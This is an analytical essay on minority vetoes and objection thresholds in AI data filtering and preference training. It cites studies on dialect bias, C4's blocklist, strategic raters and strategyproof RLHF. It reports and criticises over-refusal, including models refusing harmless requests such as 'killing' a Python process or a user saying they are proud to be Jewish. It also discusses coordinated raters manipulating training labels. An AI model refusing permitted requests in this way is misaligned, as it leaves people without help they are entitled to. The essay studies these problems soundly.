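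A model can also vary its answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes matching a model's behaviour to the share of people who hold each preference, so that a 10% minority influences roughly a tenth of the outcome. This suits questions of style or opinion, where a mixture of answers is fairer than a single one. It doesn't protect a minority from an answer it finds degrading, since the model would still give that answer most of the time. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate models for groups that disagree deeply. That removes much of the need for a veto, but a government that wants one system for all its citizens can't do it.

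The method most like a value dam is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023 and which treats harm as a constraint. Raters judge separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. The developer trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then makes the AI model as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. However, the limit applies to average harm over many requests, so a few very harmful answers can pass if the rest are mild. The harm scores also come from pooled comparisons, so if 90% of raters see nothing wrong with an answer, the objections of the other 10% may raise its harm score too little for the constraint to stop it.

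## Hostile objections and default outcomes in data filtering and labelling

With an objection threshold in AI training, nobody would need a riot to silence a speaker. A small share of raters could keep text out of the training data just by marking it unacceptable. The worry is that the rule would then turn against the minorities it was meant to protect, for these reasons:

1. The rule counts objections without asking for reasons, so dislike of a group counts as much as harm.
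2. Text by or about some groups attracts more objections than similar text by or about others.
3. When objections reach the threshold, the developer leaves the text out, labels it unsafe or trains the model to refuse.
4. A rule meant to protect minorities can therefore remove text by or about them.

Suppose raters judge two blog posts, one about a man's first date with a woman and the other about a man's first date with a man. Four percent of the raters object to reading about anyone's dates, and another 8% object only to gay couples. A rule that removes any post at least 10% of raters object to would keep the first post and remove the second. Majority rule would keep both, so in this case the lower threshold gives hostile raters a power they wouldn't otherwise have.

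Developers could ask raters for reasons, as discussed earlier under heckler's vetoes, but raters don't always give them. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people judged AI-generated images and were invited to explain their ratings. They gave 31,980 responses but only 5,372 comments, so at least four in five responses had no explanation in the rater's own words.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

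The classic evidence that objections fall unevenly concerns dialect. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets learned the same pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or its author identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five.

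Sap and his co-authors blamed annotators' insensitivity to dialect, which is closer to misreading than to hostility. They proposed drawing annotators' attention to the writer's dialect or race. That may help an annotator who mistakes a friendly remark for an insult, but it won't sway one who dislikes the writer's group. The research is therefore good evidence that objections are uneven, but much weaker evidence that they are hostile.

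Under an objection threshold, raters who honestly misread posts can do as much damage as hostile raters. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of misreading a harmless post in mainstream English and a 15% chance of misreading one in another dialect. The table shows how often each rule would block these posts.

| Flags needed to block | Mainstream English | Other dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 3% |
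| 1 of 5 | 23% | 56% |
| 10 of 100 | 3% | 94% |

A large panel filters out most random mistakes, but it will reliably treat a misreading shared by 15% of raters as a real objection. A difference of ten percentage points in raters' error rates then determines whether the panel keeps or removes almost every harmless post.

### The word list behind C4

The best-known evidence on what filters remove comes from C4, a collection of English web pages used to train several early language models. C4 excluded any page that contained a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

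Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word-list filter. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages (about 8%) but 21% of the text, probably because longer pages have more chances to include a listed word. They then used a model trained on tweets to estimate each page's dialect. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English.

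Many of the removed pages were not pornographic. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms tested, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a sample checked by hand, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Those error rates are high, but most of the pages in that sample were the kind the filter was meant to remove.

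The dialect figures may exaggerate the difference, because a model that classifies dialect by vocabulary could count some listed words as signs of African American English. The list was also not the main reason that dialect was scarce in C4. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages that remained, and by my calculation it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list.

A blocklist also removes pages without anyone voting on them or reading them. Whoever puts a word on the list removes every page that contains it, including pages that almost any reader would have accepted. Developers often borrow blocklists that other people made for different purposes. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used a list of about 3.7 million adult web addresses that schools normally use to control internet access. People and automated tools contribute to the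 list, and one man updates it two or three times a week.

Like an objection threshold, a blocklist removes a page for a single fault, whatever its merits. C4 therefore shows that a filter aimed at offensive material can affect minorities most even if nobody intends it, but it doesn't show how a panel would vote. Raters who read a page about marriage law would probably not object to it because of one word, so they might remove far fewer harmless pages than the blocklist did, though they might remove more if many of them disliked gay people.

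### Newer filters and reward models

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on web pages collected in August 2024. They counted how many mentions of people each filter removed, and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the results for six of the filters.

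| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

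The first five filters look for harmful text, and each removed at least as large a share of mentions of women as of men of the same origin. This is partly because of pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Differences by origin were less consistent. The C4 list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people, while the Hatebase list removed more. The last filter, which looks for high-quality writing, removed more mentions of men than of women.

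The results depended heavily on the filter. The profanity-check classifier removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men, while Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, removed mentions of all four groups at almost the same rate. However, the audit covers only people well known enough to appear in the database. It also didn't test dialect, so it can't show whether newer filters still remove African American English as often as C4's list did.

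A different audit, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), did test dialect, but in reward models rather than filters. It gave 17 reward models pairs of answers that people had already compared, both in mainstream English and machine-translated into African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect. The models picked the answer people preferred about four percentage points less often in the translated version, a statistically significant drop for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the mainstream version of the same text higher.

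The results were less clear when Mire and colleagues used text that people had written. Six models gave mainstream English significantly higher scores, nine gave African American Language higher scores, and two showed no significant difference. Awkward machine translation may therefore explain some of the earlier preference for mainstream English. The errors also didn't always make a model stricter. When a request for a partner's phone PIN was in mainstream English, one reward model preferred a refusal, but in the translated version it preferred an answer that gave the number.

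Unequal treatment persists in newer filters and reward models, but it varies much more between them than the C4 study alone would suggest. None of these systems used an objection threshold. The audits therefore support the premise that objections and removals can fall unevenly, but they don't show that a threshold would make matters worse.

### Who pays for a cautious default

In AI training, as in politics, a threshold makes the default outcome more likely. Any default, even one that looks safe, can harm people who had no part in the decision.

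Leaving text out of training data harms people who write in a similar way or want to know about the same subject. Dodge and colleagues expect that when a filter removes text from and about minorities, models will work poorly on such text. Filtering can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite research from 2024 in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering doesn't guarantee polite answers either. Dinan and colleagues describe chatbots trained on cleaned data that still responded to abuse by flirting or being aggressive themselves.

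If raters mark descriptions of sexual assault as unsafe, a filter trained on their labels may block a victim who is asking for help. Raters who see only the description have no reason to think of her. A model that refuses a harmless request also leaves the person who made it without an answer.

Researchers call this last problem over-refusal and widely use two tests for it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes XSTest as 250 hand-written safe requests and OR-Bench as 80,000 harmless requests that look harmful. A typical example is a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a computer program. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, refused to help anyone harm "any living being, including a Python process".

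In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran both tests on 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows results for six of them, and its last column gives the share of toxic OR-Bench requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Safe requests refused, XSTest | Harmful answers to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
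| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 0% | 13.8% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers was close to zero. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused two fifths of the harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a stricter default will make a model safer.

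Refusal rates also varied by group. On a third test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the ground that its answer might seem discriminatory. If the argument is right, we should expect this outcome, in which a safeguard gets in the way of the people it is supposed to protect. But Hasan and Biswas couldn't see the training data, so they couldn't establish whether raters' objections caused it.

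These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones do better. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly saturate the classic over-refusal tests. A low refusal rate is good only if a model still refuses dangerous requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 biology research requests, therefore includes a separate set of 15 requests that a well-aligned model should almost always refuse.

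Over-refusal can return when developers change a model's training. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), supervised fine-tuning raised a model's full refusals from 26% to 40% on a hard subset of OR-Bench. With the paper's own method, the model fully refused 30% and partly refused another 10%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that one earlier safety method often led models to reject harmless questions at double-digit rates, while the paper's own method kept the rate near zero. Developers can therefore avoid over-refusal, but only if they measure it and treat it as a harm. An objection threshold does neither, because it counts only objections to an answer and ignores the people who need it.

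### When a low threshold is worth its mistakes

Defenders of a low threshold can accept all this and still argue that majority labels are worse, because a majority may not notice severe harms that fall only on a few other people. Hasan and Biswas found that Airavata gave harmful answers to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model they tested. They suggest that safety datasets concentrate on the groups that get the most public attention. If so, a few disabled raters with the power to block an answer could catch harms that everyone else had missed.

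Rastogi and colleagues' study supports the claim that some groups notice more harm. They recruited similar numbers of raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 images. In comparisons between a Black and a White rater, the Black rater had a 57% chance of giving the higher harm score, where 50% would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the chance was 55%. These differences between individual judgments are modest, but they can change a small panel's verdict.

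To measure that effect, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else. Out of 450 images about bias, the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups each flagged between 24 and 28 (5% or 6%) that the other raters would probably have passed. That is a large share if those are the images that demean the group. Two automated classifiers and raters trained in a written safety policy also missed many of the bias cases. But the researchers deliberately chose images that people disagreed about, so the share would be smaller in ordinary data.

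*Just a strange pic* (2025) plausibly suggests that such differences may arise because women and non-White raters are more sensitive to harm in the kinds of images that more often depict them. That would make their objections especially informative. But a higher score doesn't always mean serious harm. In an example from *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), the typical rating for a picture of a stubbed toe was "slightly unsafe" among White men and "very unsafe" among East Asian women.

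The differences also depend on the subject and on what else researchers measure. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly by ethnicity, age or politics. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analysed demographics together with cultural values, using 1,416 raters and 66 items. Some of the values predicted harm ratings, while gender and ethnicity had no significant effect of their own. A developer who recruits raters only by demographic group may therefore miss the differences that most affect ratings.

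Whether a threshold protects a group also depends on the group's share of the panel. Suppose 45% of a minority and 5% of everyone else object to an image. If the minority makes up a fifth of the panel, 13% of all raters object and a 10% threshold blocks the image. If it makes up 6%, only 7.4% object and the image stays, even though the raters best placed to see the harm object at the same rate as before.

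Ali and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping minority judgments in training. They trained seven models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in different ways, and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

| How they combined the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater at random | −0.146 |
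| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Majority voting did little better than picking one rater at random, which is a strong argument against discarding dissent. But averaging, which gives nobody a veto, worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The unanimity rule, the closest to a veto, did worst. It removed an item from the training data if even one rater dissented, and raters disagreed about 85% of the items, so very little was left to learn from. This is not a fair test of an objection threshold that labels disputed items unsafe instead of dropping them, but it shows how much a developer can lose by assuming that excluding data is harmless.

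Defenders also argue convincingly that losing a document usually matters less than blocking a law. When a parliament blocks a reform, everyone lives under the old law, but if a developer drops one harmless page, the model can still learn from millions of others. C4 kept 365 million. There may be far fewer pages for a small group. By the figures above, C4's list reduced the pages in African American English from about 440,000 to 255,000. A low threshold is therefore easiest to defend when the possible harm is severe and plenty of similar text would remain.

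### How one block spreads, and why it is hard to see

A minority that blocks a bill has to object again if a similar one comes up. In AI training, a model learns from the labels on some items how to treat others, so a block can also affect how it treats text that nobody has judged.

Suppose a panel blocks 12 of 100 posts that contain the word "gay", but three in every 100 posts on other subjects. A classifier based only on this word would give every post containing it a 12% chance of being unacceptable. It would remove none of these posts with a cut-off of 50%, but all of them with a cut-off of 10%, including the 88 that the panel accepted and any others that the panel never saw.

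Real classifiers use many more cues than one word, but they make similar mistakes. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* cites research that traces over-refusal to "refusal triggers", cues in the wording of a request that a model learned to associate with refusal during safety training. The Python process is an example, since the model reacted to the word "kill" rather than its meaning. Such generalization can also be useful. If raters object to a slur, a model that has learned the pattern may also catch a new spelling that no rater has seen.

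A learned block is also much harder to challenge than a vote. A parent who wants a book back in a school library can find out which book the school removed and usually what the complaint said. A person who gets a refusal from a chatbot can't tell whether it came from a hostile rater, a misread joke or a sensible rule. The author of a web page that a filter removed will probably never know. Even if the objectors change their minds, the finished model stays the same until the developer retrains it.

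Outside researchers often can't trace the cause either. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe their filters in general terms or not at all. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that mentioned no filter for harmful text. Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4 had lost because its word list was public and anyone could run the filter with and without it. Outsiders could inspect a panel's objections as easily only if the developer recorded them, published the text those objections had removed, and tested a model trained without the blocks.

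## Strategic raters and opposed groups in preference training

Raters may also block an answer they could accept, either to change what the model says or to gain something in return. A member of parliament who blocks an acceptable proposal has a stake in the outcome, some idea of how the others will vote and, if holding out for a concession, somebody to bargain with. Most paid raters have little of any of these.

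The Community Alignment dataset, a collection of 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers, is a typical case. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters earned a fixed hourly rate of $28 to $90, depending on their country and education, whichever answers they chose. The median rater made 67 comparisons, about 0.03% of the total, so no individual could expect to change a model trained on the data. A rater also couldn't hold out for better terms, because the developer could hire someone else. People on fixed pay have more reason to be careless than to lie, and the researchers used training, attention tests and audits to guard against carelessness.

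Some paid raters will still have strong political views and want the model to share them. A low threshold for blocking an item gives these raters much more power. If a single flag is enough, a rater who sees 67 items can block all 67.

Open public input carries a greater risk. Suppose a developer invites anyone to comment on a list of proposed principles and drops any principle that 10% of respondents oppose. If 1,000 people respond of their own accord, an organised group needs only 112 recruits to make up a tenth of the responses. Its leaders can then act as holdouts, offering to withdraw their objection in return for a change elsewhere in the list.

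Choosing respondents by lot is a good defence, because a group with 1% of the population would get about ten of 1,000 places however well organised it was. Conitzer and colleagues point developers to research on selecting citizens' assemblies by lot. They also mention liquid democracy, in which people can give their vote to someone else. That would make organising easier, since one leader could collect 112 people's votes without any of them reading the principles.

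### How much a small group can block

Suppose 5% of a pool of raters agree to flag every answer favourable to some political party, and the developer assigns five random raters to each item. If one flag is enough to block an item, the group can block 23% of its targets (1 − 0.95⁵). Under majority rule, it needs three members among the five raters to block an item by itself, which happens for about 0.1% of items. If half of the other raters also object to an item, the group raises the chance of a majority block from 50% to about 55%.

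Raters who flag 5% of items by mistake would produce the same percentages, but across every subject, while an organised group can target one. If 200 of 100,000 items concern the party, the group removes about 45 of them. This raises the overall share of blocked items by less than 0.05 percentage points, so a developer who watches only that figure will miss the campaign.

Large panels are good at separating sincere minorities from random mistakes, but they protect less well against raters who coordinate. The table assumes that nobody sincerely objects to the items and that raters outside the coordinating group flag 5% of them by mistake.

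| Flags needed to block | Blocked with no group | Blocked when 5% coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 40% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10 of 100 | 3% | 52% |

The panel of 100 does worst against the group, because mistakes already bring the count about halfway to the threshold and the group supplies the rest. The developer could raise the threshold to 15%, but would then fail to protect sincere minorities of 10 to 15%.

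### The price of preventing manipulation

Ideally, a training method would never reward anyone for lying. Economists call such a method strategyproof. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked what a developer would give up by using one. In their model, each of k raters compares a fixed list of pairs of answers. Raters have private scores for the answers but can choose as if their scores were different. They care only about how the finished model behaves, and the developer wants the behaviour with the highest average score. Other researchers, who study data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data), have designed methods that tolerate some false feedback.

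Existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. One of the paper's examples involves only two raters. Call them Dana and Eli, and suppose Dana cares only about how lively an answer is and Eli only about how detailed it is. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 for liveliness and 0 for detail.

- If both are honest, A has a total of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model learns to give A.
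- If Dana pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes liveliness, her reported score for A falls to 0. A's total falls to 0.5, and the model learns to give B.

Dana gains 0.25 by lying and Eli loses 0.5. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. This can happen when the rater strongly disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care about a quality that matters to nobody.

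Ruling out manipulation altogether is also expensive. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average score. With ten raters, that is a tenth. The argument has three steps:

1. Any strategyproof training method can be turned into a voting rule that never rewards lying.
2. By a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.
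3. Both can go badly wrong. A rule that follows one voter will choose an answer worth 1 to that voter and nothing to the other nine over an answer worth 0.99 to that voter and 1 to everyone else. A rule that chooses between two fixed options fails when both are worth almost nothing to anybody.

The theorem does not show that such losses are typical. It also assumes that each person's score is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and that different people's scores can meaningfully be added. For paid raters, preventing lies may not justify such losses, since few of them have much reason to lie.

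The paper's own proposal accepts a small incentive to lie in return for much better results. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each quality, takes the median weight, and allows for the uncertainty in the estimates. If five raters' weights for detail are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3. It stays at 3 if the last rater claims a weight of 100, whereas the average would rise from 4 to 22. The limit on how much a rater can gain by lying shrinks as raters compare more answers, roughly halving when the number of comparisons quadruples.

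This method also assumes that the model can adjust each quality independently of the others. That is often unrealistic, because a more detailed answer is usually longer.

The median also ignores how strongly a minority feels. Suppose nine raters give frankness a weight of 1, and a tenth, who says frank answers hurt them badly, gives it −50. The average is −4.1, but the median is still 1, so the model learns to be frank. The median protects the other nine if the tenth is bluffing, but it fails the tenth if the harm is real. A minority veto has the opposite fault, because it protects the tenth rater even if they are bluffing.

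### Deciding each choice separately

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more hopeful result. They set aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy comparisons and ask how to combine the preferences that people report. They show that nobody gains by lying about their preferences if the system decides each choice between two answers by a separate vote and extra support never makes an answer less likely. The proof assumes that a person's total satisfaction is the sum of what they get from the separate choices.

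An objection threshold can meet this condition if the only outcomes are to keep or block an item and each rater states which they prefer. It fails if the rule counts only strong objections, because a rater with a mild dislike then gains by overstating it. It can also fail when a model generalises from its labels, because a rater might flag a harmless joke they like in the hope that the model will stop making a whole class of jokes.

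The paper's main example of a strategyproof rule is random dictatorship. For each choice, the system picks one person at random and does what that person prefers. Lying can't help, because people who lie get a worse answer if the system picks them and change nothing if it doesn't. A single model can imitate this rule by giving each answer with a probability equal to the share of people who favour it. Under ideal conditions, standard preference training produces such a model. If 80% of raters prefer college advice that leaves out the Pell Grant, the model leaves the grant out 80% of the time.

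Developers usually then train the model towards the highest-scoring answer, which again gives raters a reason to lie. In an earlier example, 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. Standard reward training gives B the highest score, with an average of 72.5% against A's 55%. But if 36 of the 55 falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 54.5% and A wins. Here the majority lies, which removes the protection that the Borda count happened to give the minority.

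Random dictatorship does badly when a few people care a great deal and most people mildly prefer the opposite. Under this rule, the town whose new road would ruin ten shopkeepers would build it nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large compared with the best possible result. When they tested the rule on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the losses were limited because this pattern of preferences did not arise.

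They also tried guaranteeing each person a minimum level of satisfaction, such as the level they would get from a model that chose between answers at random. Among 2,387 Community Alignment raters, some fell below that level under standard training, under random dictatorship, and even under a rule that maximised total satisfaction. Guaranteeing a minimum prevented this, but average satisfaction fell as the minimum rose. Most of the drop came from protecting a few people who disagreed sharply with the rest.

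### Four answers to one question

Opposed groups can cause problems even if every rater is honest. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong, and the developer considers four answers: affirm it, deny it, present both sides, or decline to answer. Of 100 raters, ten think abortion is gravely wrong and object to any answer that denies this or treats it as an open question. Another ten think abortion is a basic right and object to any answer that calls it wrong or treats the question as open. The other 80 can accept all four answers, and most would like to hear both sides.

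| Answer | Objections | 10% threshold | 15% threshold | 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm | 10 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Deny | 10 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Present both sides | 20 | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| Decline | 0 | allowed | allowed | allowed |

At a 10% threshold the model can only decline, although each of the other answers is acceptable to at least 80 raters. This over-refusal would leave users without help thinking about the question. If the ten raters who oppose abortion also reject silence as moral cowardice, no answer is left. The developer then has to use a default, which will probably be the refusal those raters rejected.

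At 15%, the rule allows the model to take either side but not to present both, because only the balanced answer offends both groups. The proportional veto would avoid this. With four answers, a group needs more than a quarter of the raters to block one, so neither group could block any of them.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid settling on one answer. A model could list several representative views in a single response, or it could vary its answers, since any one answer to a controversial question leaves out something relevant. Listing views is much like presenting both sides, so in this example 20% would still object. Varying the answer does not satisfy people who think the model should never give a certain answer.

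### How far people disagree about chatbot answers

How common such deadlocks would be depends on how often opposed groups find each other's preferred answers unacceptable. The best recent data measure which answers people prefer, which is slightly different. Zhang, Milli and their co-authors surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose between four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of a Llama model.

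A user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, might want either comfort that draws on their faith or purely secular advice. The researchers placed each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners. People within each country therefore disagreed considerably, and giving each country its own model would not remove that disagreement.

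The researchers also tested 21 AI models on the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in a secular, self-expressive region that contained only 41% of people's scores. GPT-4o, which classified the models' answers, was right 80–91% of the time on answers whose values the researchers already knew.

Zhang and colleagues show that this uniformity limits what raters can choose. When they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one that stressed security. When they prompted the model for four answers with diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. A religious minority might therefore block every candidate answer only because the set included none it could accept. A developer should look for new answers before concluding that two groups are deadlocked. A reply to a grieving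 user could include a question about whether they have a faith, which both religious and secular raters might accept.

These figures don't show how often an objection threshold would leave no answer, because a person who picks the religious answer may also find the secular one acceptable. The researchers also chose three of the four answers to differ in values, so ordinary answers would probably divide people less. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people in the kidney and food data mostly cared about the same things to different degrees, while people in Community Alignment often wanted opposite things. Conflicting vetoes are much more likely when people want opposite things.

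Community Alignment could help answer the question directly. It includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, and raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Researchers could search those explanations for raters who found an answer unacceptable, rather than merely preferring another. But ten people are too few to tell a 10% minority from one unusual rater.

### Does the conflict depend on a single shared model?

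Mishra makes a more general claim, that no democratic procedure can align one model with everyone. He applies two theorems about voting to preference training. Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. It says that no rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
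- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- No single person always decides.

Mishra concludes that there is no unique right way to combine raters' judgments. Two developers could hire raters with identical views and still end up with different models, so he recommends that developers publish their voting rules. This is good advice, but the theorem doesn't make democratic training impossible. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual response is to relax the second condition, as many reasonable voting rules do. The Borda count is one of these rules, so standard reward training already relaxes that condition. An objection threshold also avoids the theorem, because it removes options without ranking the rest.

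Mishra's second argument uses Sen's theorem about the conflict between rights and unanimous preferences, but his example does not produce that conflict. Two raters consider three statements about a political party, which say (1) that it is fascist, (2) that it is not, and (3) that the matter is complicated. Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets B decide between 1 and 3, and also between 2 and 3. B's choices leave statement 2. Because B ranks it first, there is no other statement that both raters prefer, so choosing it respects both B's rights and the raters' shared preferences.

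A conflict would arise if B ranked the statements 1, 2, 3, with A deciding between 1 and 3 and B deciding between 2 and 3. Then A's right rules out 1, B's right rules out 3, and both raters' preference for 1 over 2 rules out 2. The mistake in the example does not affect Sen's theorem.

Mishra's solution is to build separate models, each aligned with a particular group of users. If A and B each had their own chatbot, and each cared only about what their own chatbot said, their preferences would not need to be combined and neither theorem would be a problem. In that sense, his argument depends on everyone sharing one model.

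Sen's conflict can arise even with separate models if people also care about what other people's models say. If his two readers had separate chatbots, and each cared whether the other's would write erotic fiction, the same circle could appear.

### Shares of influence in place of vetoes

When people have to share a model, it could give each group influence in proportion to its size. Alamdari and colleagues extend Moulin's proportional veto from a list of options to AI policies, which specify how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. Because there are infinitely many policies, they measure each group's veto by volume rather than by number. They represent each policy as a point in a geometric shape, placed according to how often the system ends up in each situation and takes each action there. A group with 10% of the people can veto just under 10% of the shape's volume.

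For example, suppose a model can only affirm or deny some claim, and a policy is the percentage of the time it affirms. A group of 10% that hates the affirmative answer can veto policies above 90%, and an opposed group of the same size can veto policies below 10%. Policies from 10% to 90% remain, so each group can stop the model from always giving the answer it hates, but can't rule that answer out entirely.

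The procedure for finding an acceptable policy works as it does for a list of options, except that each of the n people in turn removes slightly less than 1/n of the original volume. The system then chooses the remaining policy with the highest total score. Which policies a person removes depends only on how they rank them, so multiplying all their scores by ten gives them no extra veto power. They might still gain by lying about their ranking.

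This definition is attractive but unlikely to be applied directly to a chatbot soon, because a language model faces an enormous number of possible situations and the method requires measuring volumes in a space with a dimension for each situation and action. The paper's experiments simulate agents who disagree about which of five warehouses to monitor, and they compare other rules without testing the veto core. One of those rules, quantile fairness, guarantees that, regardless of group size, there is a policy every person likes at least as much as about 37% of all possible policies. A 6% minority might value that guarantee more than a veto over 6% of policies.

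The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* is easier to apply because it needs only ordinary comparisons between answers. It tries to give each answer with a frequency equal to the share of raters who rank it first. Comparisons don't show that share directly, but they set an upper limit on it, because an answer can't be the first choice of more raters than prefer it in its weakest head-to-head comparison. In the example with 55 and 45 raters, these limits are 55% for A, 45% for B and zero for C. The method gives the answers in those proportions, which here match the raters' first choices. With more answers, the match is usually less exact.

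This method uses only first choices, so it gives nobody a veto. The 45 raters who rank A last would see it 55% of the time, even though everyone ranks B first or second. The veto core is instead based on what groups like least.

Proportional influence limits what a group can gain by lying. The paper proves that a group with a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite answer above (1 + w)/2 of the responses. This is a weak limit, since it allows a 10% group to reach 55%. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, lying raised the share of a group's favourite film by about six percentage points on average under standard training, but by less than a tenth of a point under one version of the new method.

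### When other people have to live with the answer

Letting users choose how their own model behaves is the best solution where the answer matters only to them. A religious user can ask for comfort that draws on their faith, and a secular user can ask for something else. Neither needs a veto or has a reason to lie, since their choices affect only their own answers. But the developer has to learn what each user wants. The Community Alignment dataset was designed partly for this purpose, and its median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in the earlier PRISM dataset.

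Letting communities choose is less satisfactory, because communities contain minorities too. Suppose a religious school sets its chatbot to tell pupils that homosexuality is sinful. A gay pupil there is worse off than under a national model that had to satisfy many groups. The pupil also can't easily go elsewhere. Letting each family choose would help some pupils, but not those whose parents agree with the school.

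Separate models also fail when an answer harms someone who isn't using the model. If a user wants help writing abusive messages to a neighbour, the neighbour can't change the model's settings. The same is true of people whom a model defames or whose job applications it ranks. Some decisions can't vary from person to person. When two patients need the same kidney, for example, the hospital can't use a different algorithm for each patient to decide who gets it.

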